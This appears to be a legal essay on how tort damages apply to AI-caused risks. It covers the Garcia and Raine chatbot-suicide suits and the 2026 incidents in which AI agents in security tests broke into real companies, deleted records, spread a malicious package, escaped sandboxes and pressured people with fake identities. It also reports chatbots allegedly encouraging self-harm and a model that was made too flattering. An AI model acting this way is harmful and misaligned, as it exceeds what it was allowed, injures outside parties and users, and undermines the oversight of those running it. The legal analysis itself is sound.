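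The opponents' 28 states include Connecticut and Illinois, which scaled damages for Petriello and Dillon to the probability of future harm. New Jersey denied Roger Mauro damages for his cancer risk, but since 1987 it has allowed recovery for medical monitoring without a physical injury, except in product liability cases. A healthy person exposed to a poison could therefore do better in New Jersey than in Connecticut or Illinois, even though New Jersey seems stricter about future harm.

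Two recent decisions have changed who is on the opponents' list, but not how many there are. In October 2025 an appeals court in Colorado rejected a claim by people living near a plant that sterilizes medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer. The class excluded anyone who already had cancer from the gas. The residents argued that absorbing the gas was a physical change to their bodies, but the judges wanted evidence of an actual ill effect. Yeary (2025), who writes for a blog by defense lawyers, counts Colorado as the fifth state in a row to refuse. The Colorado Supreme Court (2026) declined to review the case in August, although Justice Hood would have heard it.

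Georgia was on the list of 28, but its Supreme Court ruled on August 18, 2026 that the question is still open. The case arose from a September 2024 fire at a pool-chemical plant in Conyers. The fire sent up a plume visible 30 miles away, and officials ordered more than 17,000 people to evacuate. Residents asked a federal court for a monitoring fund, and that court asked Georgia's justices whether state law allows one. Alston & Bird's *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open* (2026) explains that the residents must first show a legal injury, which need not be physical. An invasion of their property might be enough. At the start of a case, "imminent and substantial" harm might also be enough. The residents must also show that damages would not be an adequate remedy.

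### False terrorist alerts and stolen data

The Georgia court's phrase "imminent and substantial" had appeared earlier in a case about stolen medical records. The harm from stolen personal information may come years later or never, so the victims face much the same problem as people who have breathed a carcinogen. In federal court they must also establish standing by showing that they have suffered a concrete harm that entitles them to sue.

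The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report marked him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only first and last names. All 8,185 class members had false alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months the case covered. There was no evidence that the alerts for the other 6,332 had left the company's files.

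The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports had been sent out could sue for damages over the alerts. Justice Kavanaugh compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter left in its author's desk drawer. The 6,332 argued that the company might have sent out their reports at any time. He answered that a risk of future harm can support a court order to prevent it, but can support damages only if the risk itself causes a separate harm. On this reasoning, a driver who gets home safely after sharing the road with a reckless one has no grounds to sue.

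TransUnion had sent about 23% of the false alerts in only seven months, a higher risk than any that Dillon's doctors described. Justice Thomas, dissenting, asked what percentage would be enough if 23% was not. He also noted that the ruling might move such cases to state courts, which do not have to follow the federal rule on standing.

Federal appeals courts have since let many data-breach victims sue. In 2023 the Second Circuit accepted that the time and money a woman had spent protecting herself after hackers took her Social Security number was the separate harm Kavanaugh had required. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that, among the victims of a single breach, only those who had found their driver's license numbers on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data, could sue for damages. This division is close to the one between the 1,853 and the 6,332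 class members in *TransUnion*.

Thomas's prediction did not help plaintiffs in Illinois. In *Petta v. Christie Business Holdings* (2025), a patient sued a clinic after someone broke into one of its email accounts, which contained patients' Social Security numbers and insurance details. She could not show that anyone had taken her data. The Illinois Supreme Court held that an increased risk of harm does not give a plaintiff standing to seek damages, even in a state court. The court had treated the increased risk from lead exposure similarly in *Berry*, five years earlier.

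Georgia's Supreme Court was more generous to plaintiffs in *Collins v. Athens Orthopedic Clinic* (2019). A hacker had stolen the records of about 200,000 patients, demanded a ransom and offered some of the data for sale. The court let the claims go forward because the patients had alleged an imminent and substantial risk of identity theft. The residents of Conyers relied on that decision. The Chamber of Commerce argued in its brief that their case was different because a disease that may appear one day is not imminent. The 2026 ruling leaves a lower court to decide whether the risk from the chemical plume was closer to the risk from the theft or to a distant possibility.

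Added risk can give a plaintiff standing in federal court, but the negligence claim can still fail for lack of a present injury, as Berry's did. After a thief took a laptop containing the details of about 97,000 Starbucks employees, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2010 that they had standing because of the added risk. It then rejected their negligence claim because Washington law required an actual loss.

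### Which precautions an AI company might have to pay for

People whom an AI system has endangered but not yet hurt will seldom recover damages for the risk itself, but they may recover what they reasonably spend to protect themselves. Whether they can recover that expense depends largely on whether the precaution is a medical test.

| Who is in danger | Precaution | Chance of recovering the cost |
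|---|---|---|
| Patients given too much of a drug by an AI system, with no damage so far | Kidney tests | Fair in states that allow monitoring; poor in Illinois and New Hampshire |
| Patients whose scans an AI system may have misread | Repeat scans | Good under the Institute's rule; poor in states that require a toxic substance |
| People whose records an AI agent copied | Credit monitoring | Better if the records have appeared for sale |
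| Families near a chemical plant that an AI agent entered and left | Alarms, or moving away | Poor almost everywhere |

The Institute's rule would make the most difference in the second row. Florida, Pennsylvania and West Virginia require proof of exposure to a hazardous substance, and in 2005 a Pennsylvania court used that requirement to reject a claim by women whose hospital had allegedly been careless in reviewing their Pap smears. If software had made the mistake, the women would have lost for the same reason. Under the Institute's rule, they would have to show only that the mistake had significantly raised their risk and that new tests would help.

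The Institute's rule covers only medical care, and medical tests can't detect the danger to the families near the plant, which is that the AI agent might come back. The rule would not reimburse them for an alarm or a new house, even though they might spend as much on protection as the patients do, and with as good a reason.

Even a successful monitoring claim leaves most of the added risk uncompensated. Suppose the overdose added 1.2 percentage points to each patient's chance of a kidney failure that would cost $1 million. Damages scaled to that added risk would be $12,000 per patient, or $120 million for 10,000 patients. Kidney tests at $150 a year for ten years would cost the company $1,500 per patient, or $15 million in total. Patients whose kidneys later failed could still recover damages if they could prove the overdose was the cause and the company could still pay.

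The price of a test also doesn't depend on the severity of the disease. If kidney failure cost each victim $10 million, the value of the risk would be ten times as high, but the tests would still cost $1,500. A company deciding how much to spend on safety would therefore expect to owe the same amount for monitoring in both cases. For a tail risk, it may owe nothing, because a one-in-10,000 chance of even a very large loss could easily count as insignificant under the first requirement.

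The families near the plant would have a better argument, at least in Georgia, if the agent had released a plume that physically contaminated their gardens. They could claim an invasion of their property and then ask for monitoring.

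## The chatbot lawsuits: rare AI harms that have already happened

Unlike the families near the chemical plant, who are in danger but have not yet been hurt, Megan Garcia and the parents of Adam Raine have already suffered a loss. Each family lost a teenage son to suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. Such deaths are rare among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, and few people would have thought either boy's death probable beforehand. The reasonable-certainty rule does not bar recovery for these deaths on the ground that they were improbable, because it applies only to future losses.

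### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. He died in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had just rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal. Garcia alleged that her son's long and intimate conversations with the chatbots led to his suicide (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). She asked for compensatory and punitive damages and a court order against the practices she blamed.

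In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the case. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech, but Conway was not prepared to hold that at that early stage. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also let the negligence claim proceed, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had inflicted emotional distress on purpose. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling meant only that Garcia could try to prove them.

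She never had to because the parties settled, so no jury decided what caused Sewell's death or how much to award for it. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported winning bids of over $32 million for the app and $20 million from Disney, mainly for a license to some of its intellectual property. A bankruptcy judge is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, 2026. Families with unpaid claims will have to compete with the company's other creditors.

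Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died the following April. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that Adam had told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts for months, and that its replies had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. They want damages for their own loss and for Adam's suffering before he died, plus punitive damages. They did not name an amount because California does not let plaintiffs do so in a wrongful death complaint.

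In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

In October 2026, the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in the same San Francisco court, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). On December 1, 2026, families in a San Francisco courtroom were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

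### Lost support, and a possible relapse

If the Raines' case reaches a jury, the jurors will have to decide whether OpenAI was careless and whether that carelessness caused Adam's death. They will not reduce the damages to reflect how unlikely the death was beforehand.

Reasonable certainty matters when the jury decides what the family would have received in later years. California lets parents claim for lost companionship and for the financial support a child would have given them. The loss of companionship has already begun, and nobody doubts that it will last. Lost support is harder to prove, since a 16-year-old has no earnings record, and jurors might think it only 40% likely that he would ever have sent his parents money. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parents would then get nothing for that item. The widow of a 40-year-old engineer who died in the same way could point to his salary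 and expected working life, and might recover millions. The awards would differ because the engineer's future was more predictable, even though the two deaths may have been equally improbable.

The rule can cost a surviving user more. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a man with bipolar disorder who is suing OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and that a suicide attempt followed. Suppose a plaintiff like him has already paid $80,000 for hospital care and has a 35% chance of another episode, which would cost $200,000 to treat. If he proves negligence and causation, he recovers the $80,000. California's model jury instructions allow damages for future treatment only if he is "reasonably certain to need" it. If the court reads that as requiring a chance above 50%, he recovers nothing for the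 possible second episode.

In Connecticut or Illinois he could ask for scaled damages, though not for the full 35%, because bipolar disorder often recurs without any chatbot. If his chance of another episode was 20% before he used ChatGPT, he could ask only for the 15 percentage points it added, worth $30,000. Waiting for a relapse is also unlikely to help him, because it would be the same illness coming back, and the separate-disease rule probably would not let him sue a second time.

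### How broadly to describe the risk

The low odds of a harm help a defendant most on foreseeability. A company is negligent only if a reasonable company would have foreseen some danger and guarded against it, and whether a danger was foreseeable depends on how the court describes it. It is easy to foresee that some distressed teenagers will come to harm after long conversations with a chatbot, but almost impossible to foresee that a particular boy will die after a particular exchange.

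Abungu argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (*Journal of Tort Law*, April 2026) that the choice between a general and a narrow description of the risk could decide many cases about AI agents. In one example, an agent that schedules a hospital's operating rooms wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family will describe the risk generally, as software delaying urgent surgery. The developer will describe it narrowly, as an interaction between its planning algorithm and this hospital's data that no one could have predicted. The article is about agents that work with little or no supervision, not chatbots, but lawyers can make the same two arguments about a chatbot.

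Foreseeability can come up at three points in a negligence case. In most states, the judge considers it when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty. The jury considers it when deciding breach and again when deciding proximate cause, meaning whether the harm was connected closely enough to the carelessness for the defendant to have to pay. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from the duty question. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case when deciding duty, so a developer who persuasively describes the harm in narrow terms might win before the case reaches a jury.

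Abungu wants judges in states like New York to treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intended) as one broad category of foreseeable harm. The heart patient's family would then reach a jury without showing that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error. The main argument is that developers chose designs that perform well but are hard to interpret, so being unable to predict what those designs will do should not excuse them from liability.

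Dilan Esper, a practicing lawyer, and Gregory Keating, a law professor, have objected to removing foreseeability from the duty question, arguing partly that nobody can take precautions against something unforeseeable. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability under breach and proximate cause. That answers the objection, but it also limits what the proposal can achieve, because Abungu would leave proximate cause as it is, and a plaintiff can lose there when the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. The hospital software's developer would argue that the harm came about in just that way. The family would get a trial, but the jury would still have to choose between the two descriptions.

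Florida law divides the question in roughly this way. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a man was hurt when his trench-digging machine struck a buried electric cable. The state's highest court held that duty depends on whether the defendant created a general zone of risk, while proximate cause depends on the specific facts. This favors a plaintiff like Garcia at the start of a case, but the defendant can still contest proximate cause at trial.

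OpenAI is relying on a narrow description of the risk in another Florida case, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. That defense would be harder to use against the Raines, even if the risk were described just as narrowly, because they say OpenAI's software had flagged Adam's own messages hundreds of times.

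### When the user was already at risk

Causation may be a bigger obstacle for these families than foreseeability. Simons's method divides the risk the defendant added by the total risk, so the result depends on the risk the user already faced. Suppose a chatbot raises a healthy teenager's yearly chance of suicide from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. The chatbot accounts for three quarters of the total risk, so the family meets the preponderance test. If it instead raises a severely depressed teenager's chance from 200 in 100,000 to 300 in 100,000, it accounts for only a third, and the family fails the test, even though the chatbot added more than thirty times as much risk as in the first case.

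OpenAI's point about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is an argument of this kind. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between the death and someone else's earlier negligence, although they make exceptions.

The families have the conversations, which are better evidence than averages. No asbestos worker had anything comparable. Mathias Habib's father told KQED that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia," an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had written on the back of a painting, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." This is good evidence that the conversations shaped how he thought, but weaker evidence that he would have lived without them, which his family has to prove.

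### Rare for each user, predictable for the company

In October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI could have predicted that total quite closely without being able to identify the people in advance.

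These are conversations, not deaths, and many of the people in them would have been in distress anyway. To illustrate the company's possible liability, suppose that ChatGPT's replies cause one death a week for every 100,000 of these users, a rate invented for this example. That would be 12 deaths a week, or about 620 a year, and if each user's risk were independent of the others', the yearly total would usually fall between 575 and 675. At $5 million a death, the harm would total about $3.1 billion a year, or roughly $4 for each of ChatGPT's weekly users.

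Each of those deaths would be a catastrophe for a family, but the danger as a whole is not a tail risk, because the company would face a large, fairly steady cost that it could estimate from its own records, insure against and add to its prices. Ordinary damages suit this kind of harm reasonably well if families can prove causation, since the company pays as the deaths occur. The operator of the power grid, by contrast, would probably pay nothing for years and then owe a million households at once.

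The large number of users also weakens the argument that the danger was too remote to guard against. When jurors decide breach, they weigh how likely and how serious an injury was against the precautions available, and one improvement to a chatbot protects everybody who uses it. In the invented example, safeguards that cost $200 million a year and prevented a fifth of the deaths would avoid about $620 million of harm. OpenAI can measure whether its safeguards are improving. It reported in the same post that its newest model responded as intended in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. (Since OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, the 9% failure rate does not apply to all 1.2 million people.)

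Neither Garcia nor the Raines could make full use of these figures, because OpenAI published them after both boys had died, and jurors must judge a company by what it knew or should have known at the time. In suits over later deaths, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it did not expect suicidal users.

The risks are partly linked, because everyone using a given version of ChatGPT talks to the same model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. If a bad update tripled the death rate in the example, 36 people a week would die instead of 12. But the company could notice a rise in flagged conversations and withdraw the update, while a grid operator might get no warning before a blackout.

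## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents during security tests

In 2026, AI agents broke into real businesses during security tests, in which a developer gives a model a practice target to see how well it can hack. At least two of the organizations did not know anything had happened until the developer told them, whereas Megan Garcia and the Raines knew what they had lost before they sued. Nobody has to show that the break-ins were likely, because they have already happened. But the losses were mostly financial, and negligence law often does not cover financial losses.

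### What the developers disclosed

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four cases. In each, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's computers. Its instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

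In one case the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, an internal research model broke into a company's systems but stopped after identifying them as real. In a third, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security firm's live database. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms checking new packages for malware. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

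Anthropic had disclosed the first three break-ins in July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the worst loss in terms of data, as the model's access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's records. The post gives no dollar figure for anyone's losses.

Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. At first it called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it also blamed the models for reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue and for pursuing the task recklessly. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model had clearly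 said so about 1% of the time during the run.

Meta became the third developer to report such a break-in, according to *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 San Francisco. Meta's explanation resembled Anthropic's first one. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, the outside firm that had also run Anthropic's tests. Meta's statement referred to the victim only as a third-party service and promised a fuller report. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed a similar problem the same week. Ortutay reports that some agents in its tests, which used Anthropic and OpenAI models, had directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organizations. One agent invented online identities to pressure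 someone into approving malicious code. In this case, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

OpenAI's agents carried out the largest known attack in July, when they escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 700 agents, according to a state complaint summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

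### Who has sued

No company that an agent broke into appears to have sued a developer. An advocacy group and a state filed the two lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack, both mainly to change what OpenAI does.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29. Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the group wants a court order against unauthorized access to other people's computers. The suit relies partly on California's computer-crime law, which covers people who access a system "knowingly and without permission." Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a developer from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely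 without merit."

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance (an interference with rights the public shares). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the ground that OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Abungu recommends describing the risk this broadly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

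The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and to pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties could reach $400,000. Counting violations differently could produce a far larger sum, but the penalties would not depend on Hugging Face's losses in either case.

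### What an affected company has lost

Suppose a business suffers an attack like the one by Opus 4.7, sues the developer, and can prove negligence. Suppose also that the law allows it to recover financial losses. The figures below are invented.

| Loss | When | Size | Chance | All-or-nothing award | Scaled award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating the break-in | Past | $200,000 | Certain | $200,000 | $200,000 |
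| Restoring records and replacing passwords | Past | $100,000 | Certain | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit lost while systems were down | Past | $150,000 | Certain | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| A large customer leaving | Future | $500,000 | 30% | $0 | $150,000 |
| A second break-in through hidden access | Future | $5 million | 4% | $0 | $200,000 |
| Destruction of all the company's data | Did not happen | $50 million | None now | $0 | $0 |
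| Total | | | | $450,000 | $800,000 |

The past losses are the easiest to prove. The company has invoices for the investigation and the repairs. If it has traded for years, it can also estimate a week's lost profit from its accounts, a record Roy McAlister did not have for his clean-fuel venture.

Damages for the hidden access are harder to recover. The 4% might combine a 20% chance that the agent left a way back into the system with a 20% chance that somebody will use it. Whether the agent left a way in is a question of present fact, and courts that scale damages for future events usually still require proof that a present condition is more likely than not. Ann Petriello's surgeon thought adhesions had probably formed already, and Diane Dillon's x-ray showed the fragment in her heart. A judge could therefore refuse the company's $200,000 even in Connecticut or Illinois. The company would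 answer that the break-in itself is the present injury and created the whole 4% risk, whatever investigators eventually find.

The developer's records may settle part of this argument. Anthropic has transcripts of what its models did and reports that they never tried to conceal evidence of their actions or pursued goals beyond the task. A defendant would use those findings to argue that 20% is far too high. The victims could not easily check the findings, since the two that Anthropic had reached by July had not detected the attacks on their own.

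The company may also be able to remove the risk by rebuilding its systems to close off any hidden access. If that cost $120,000, it would be less than the $200,000 expected loss. A defendant normally pays the reasonable cost of avoiding further harm, as Geistfeld argued about medical tests. Both kinds of court could then award the $120,000 as a repair cost and nothing for a second break-in, so the choice between the two damages rules would matter much less. A court might be reluctant to award the repair cost if nobody had found any sign of hidden access. Courts have divided over similar precautions after data breaches.

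Compensatory damages can't cover the destruction of the company's data as a past loss, because it didn't happen, or as a future loss, because the attack is over. If the agent had a 10% chance of wiping everything during the attack, the expected loss at that moment was $5 million, but the chance from that attack fell to zero when it ended. Compensatory damages also can't cover businesses that might have installed Mythos 5's package if the library had taken a day to remove it instead of an hour. Only punitive damages, which Gabriel Weil proposes for near misses, could reflect harm on that scale.

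### The economic-loss rule

Under the economic-loss rule, a person whose carelessness causes a stranger only financial loss is usually not liable in negligence. In 1927 the US Supreme Court ruled that the charterers of a steamboat could not recover from a dry dock that had carelessly damaged its propeller. They had lost the use of the boat during repairs, but they did not own the propeller. Four years later, New York's highest court ruled that a lender who had relied on a careless audit of a borrower could not recover in negligence from the accountants, because they had no contract or other special relationship with the lender.

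Courts worry that liability for financial loss could spread without limit. A careless mistake that shuts down a payment network for an afternoon might cost a million shops some sales. Personal injury and property damage have more natural limits, so negligence law covers them and the financial losses they cause more generously. A factory owner whose machine is wrecked can usually recover the profits lost while it is out of use.

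An affected company would therefore try to show that the agent damaged its property. The business whose records Opus 4.7 destroyed has an argument, because it owned those records. The developer would answer that no machine was harmed and that data is not tangible property. The security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered would have a weaker claim if the model only read the contents, even if the firm spent more on its investigation. The rule could bar recovery of all $450,000 of past losses in the table, although nobody doubts that they occurred.

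In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, discusses a hypothetical very close to the security firm's position. A model repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything, and the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Ramakrishnan concludes that existing tort law offers the company no redress, citing *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). In that case, a former employee had sent mass emails to Intel's staff, and the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim because the messages had not damaged the computers or impaired how they worked.

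Computer-crime statutes can avoid this problem. California's lets the owner of a computer sue for compensatory damages, including the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or deleted anything. But the statute requires knowing access. The nonprofit suing OpenAI alleges that the company's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or "willful blindness." Either would be hard to prove against Anthropic if, as the company says, neither it nor Irregular knew that the test machines could reach the internet. The law against blaming an autonomous AI removes a defense, but the plaintiff must still prove what the developer knew.

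### Ramakrishnan's two proposals

Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the developer's duty of care. A developer would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person committed them. An affected company could then recover financial losses from a break-in if it proved that the developer had been careless.

The duty is deliberately narrow. If everyone had to guard against enabling fraud, a programming teacher might have to defend a lawsuit whenever a former student cheated somebody online. Ramakrishnan thinks an AI developer is different because it made the agent and its tendency to misbehave. The nearest precedent is a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let a defrauded outsider sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible, even though the loss was purely financial. The bank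 allegedly had reason to know the employee might commit fraud. Developers have also promised governments that they will guard against dangerous behavior by their models, and Ramakrishnan argues that they should not now be able to deny that responsibility.

The word "release" may not fit these break-ins, because they happened in tests and some of the models were not yet public. Ramakrishnan's reasoning would still cover them. He prefers negligence to product liability partly because negligence can apply to models that escape from a testing environment, whereas product liability generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution.

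His other proposal, a "malfunction" doctrine, would make fault easier to prove. Ordinarily the company would need evidence, often from an expert witness, that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. Such experts are scarce, and many have worked for the leading labs or depend on them for access to models. Under the doctrine, the company could get its case to a jury by proving that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury could infer carelessness from that behavior alone, but would not have to. Courts already allow a similar inference in some product cases, such as when a new product fails in a way that normally points to a defect.

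In July, Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely. A plaintiff could use this as ordinary evidence of carelessness and would hardly need the new doctrine. The September findings about reckless models fit the doctrine better. Ramakrishnan would allow courts to count behavior that violates a clear safety expectation, and a business with no connection to a test can reasonably expect the test not to delete its records. A plaintiff could rely on that expectation even if the developer objected, as it might, that a human tester who had been told every computer was part of an exercise would not have intended a crime.

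The doctrine would be most useful against a developer that publishes little, but a victim first has to learn about the attack. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the harm they cause. Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, and if it had not looked, some victims might never have known whom to sue. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its 80-odd incidents. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harm or report it.

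### Would a court scale damages for a compromised computer?

Even if a company gets past the economic-loss rule, it would have to persuade a court to treat damage to its computers as Connecticut treated the injury to Petriello's abdomen. Connecticut's holding refers to "a present injury," not a bodily one, so its wording could cover a damaged database. The reasons behind the holding also apply, because the single-recovery rule stops a business from returning to court after a second break-in, just as it would have stopped Petriello after a blockage. The method isn't inherently medical, since the Restatement section that Shea relied on also covers business losses, and English courts already value lost lawsuits by their chance of success.

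The evidence for such an estimate is a problem, though. The Illinois Supreme Court relied partly on doctors' improved ability to estimate future injuries, and Petriello's expert had two studies. Security firms may have good figures on how often human criminals return to a network, but a criminal who wants money behaves differently from an agent trying to finish a test. A judge who distrusted McAlister's discount rates might well distrust a 4% estimate based on ordinary hacking cases.

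I̶t is also much easier to replace a computer than a heart.

Dillon's doctors advised against removing the fragment, so money for the risk was the only remedy. A business can usually rebuild its systems at a known cost, and a court that awards that cost has little reason to award damages for the danger as well. Any remaining danger may raise the business's insurance premium or lower its price, and judges are more used to valuing those losses than a 4% chance of harm.

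These objections are strong against claims for hidden access but weaker against claims for copied data, because rebuilding a system does not retrieve records copied from it. Suppose an agent copied a company's customer records, and there is a 10% chance that they will leak and cost the company $2 million in claims. The company has a better case for $200,000 in scaled damages, since it cannot repair the problem and may be unable to sue again. The developer would try to lower the 10% estimate by showing that the only copy was on its own servers and that it had deleted that copy.

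## A worked claim for a one-in-a-thousand AI disaster

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion carelessly gives an AI system control of a region's power and water. This creates a 0.1% chance of a failure that would cost each of the region's one million residents $1 million, counting deaths, injuries and ruined property. It is a shared-cause risk, so either everyone suffers the loss or nobody does. No failure has happened yet, so the residents can point only to a risk, whereas a business whose customer records an AI agent has copied can at least point to a break-in. All the figures are invented.

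### What the residents could collect

The failure would cost $1 trillion in total, so the expected loss is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. If the residents sue now in a state with an all-or-nothing rule, they recover nothing, because the 0.1% chance of failure is far below 50%.

Under scaled damages, each resident would get 0.001 × $1 million, or $1,000, and the developer would pay $1 billion. A court would first have to waive the present-injury requirement, which neither Connecticut nor Illinois has done.

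If the residents wait and the system fails, they can sue for the full $1 trillion, but the developer has only $100 billion, so each resident would collect at most $100,000. The chance of failure is 0.1%, so the developer's expected payment is at most 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million. The real figure would probably be lower, because the developer would no longer be worth $100 billion after causing such a disaster.

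Scaled damages would therefore cost the developer at least ten times as much, in expectation, as a later lawsuit. Suppose the developer could eliminate the risk by spending $300 million on manual controls. The region would gain, since the expected loss is $1 billion. But a developer that cared only about money and expected to face only a later lawsuit would not install the controls, because it would be spending $300 million to save $100 million. It would install them if it expected to pay scaled damages.

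This difference exists only because the risk is shared. If each resident had a separate 0.1% chance of losing $1 million, about 1,000 people would suffer the loss. The developer would owe about $1 billion and could pay all of it, so each victim would recover in full. Waiting would then deter the developer as much as scaling would.

Even for a shared risk, scaled damages stop deterring the developer once it has paid them. The single-recovery rule would bar the residents from suing again, so installing the controls would no longer reduce the developer's liability. Before trial, the developer has a reason to install them, because doing so would remove the future risk and most of the award with it.

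The residents would also still be exposed to nearly all of the loss. If the system failed after they had collected, each would have $1,000 toward a $1 million loss and no right to more, whereas a resident who had waited might get $100,000. They could not use the money to insure themselves, because a million premiums of $1,000 come to $1 billion and the insurer would owe $1 trillion if the system failed.

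### From one in a million to one in ten

The $1,000 award depends on the 0.1% estimate. The table changes that estimate and keeps everything else the same.

| Chance of the disaster | Scaled award per resident | Total scaled damages | Most the developer can expect to pay if residents wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $10 million | $1 million |
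| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $100,000 | $100 billion | $10 billion |

A 1% minimum chance, like the one suggested in Australia, would rule out the claims in the first four rows. At a one-in-ten chance, scaled damages equal everything the developer has, so at any higher chance it could not pay even the scaled damages in full.

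Suppose the developer's expert testifies that the chance is one in a million and the residents' expert says one in ten. Jurors who find them equally believable might take the average, about 5%, and award each resident $50,000. Or they might choose the figure that is as many times larger than the low estimate as it is smaller than the high one, about 1 in 3,200, and award each resident $316.

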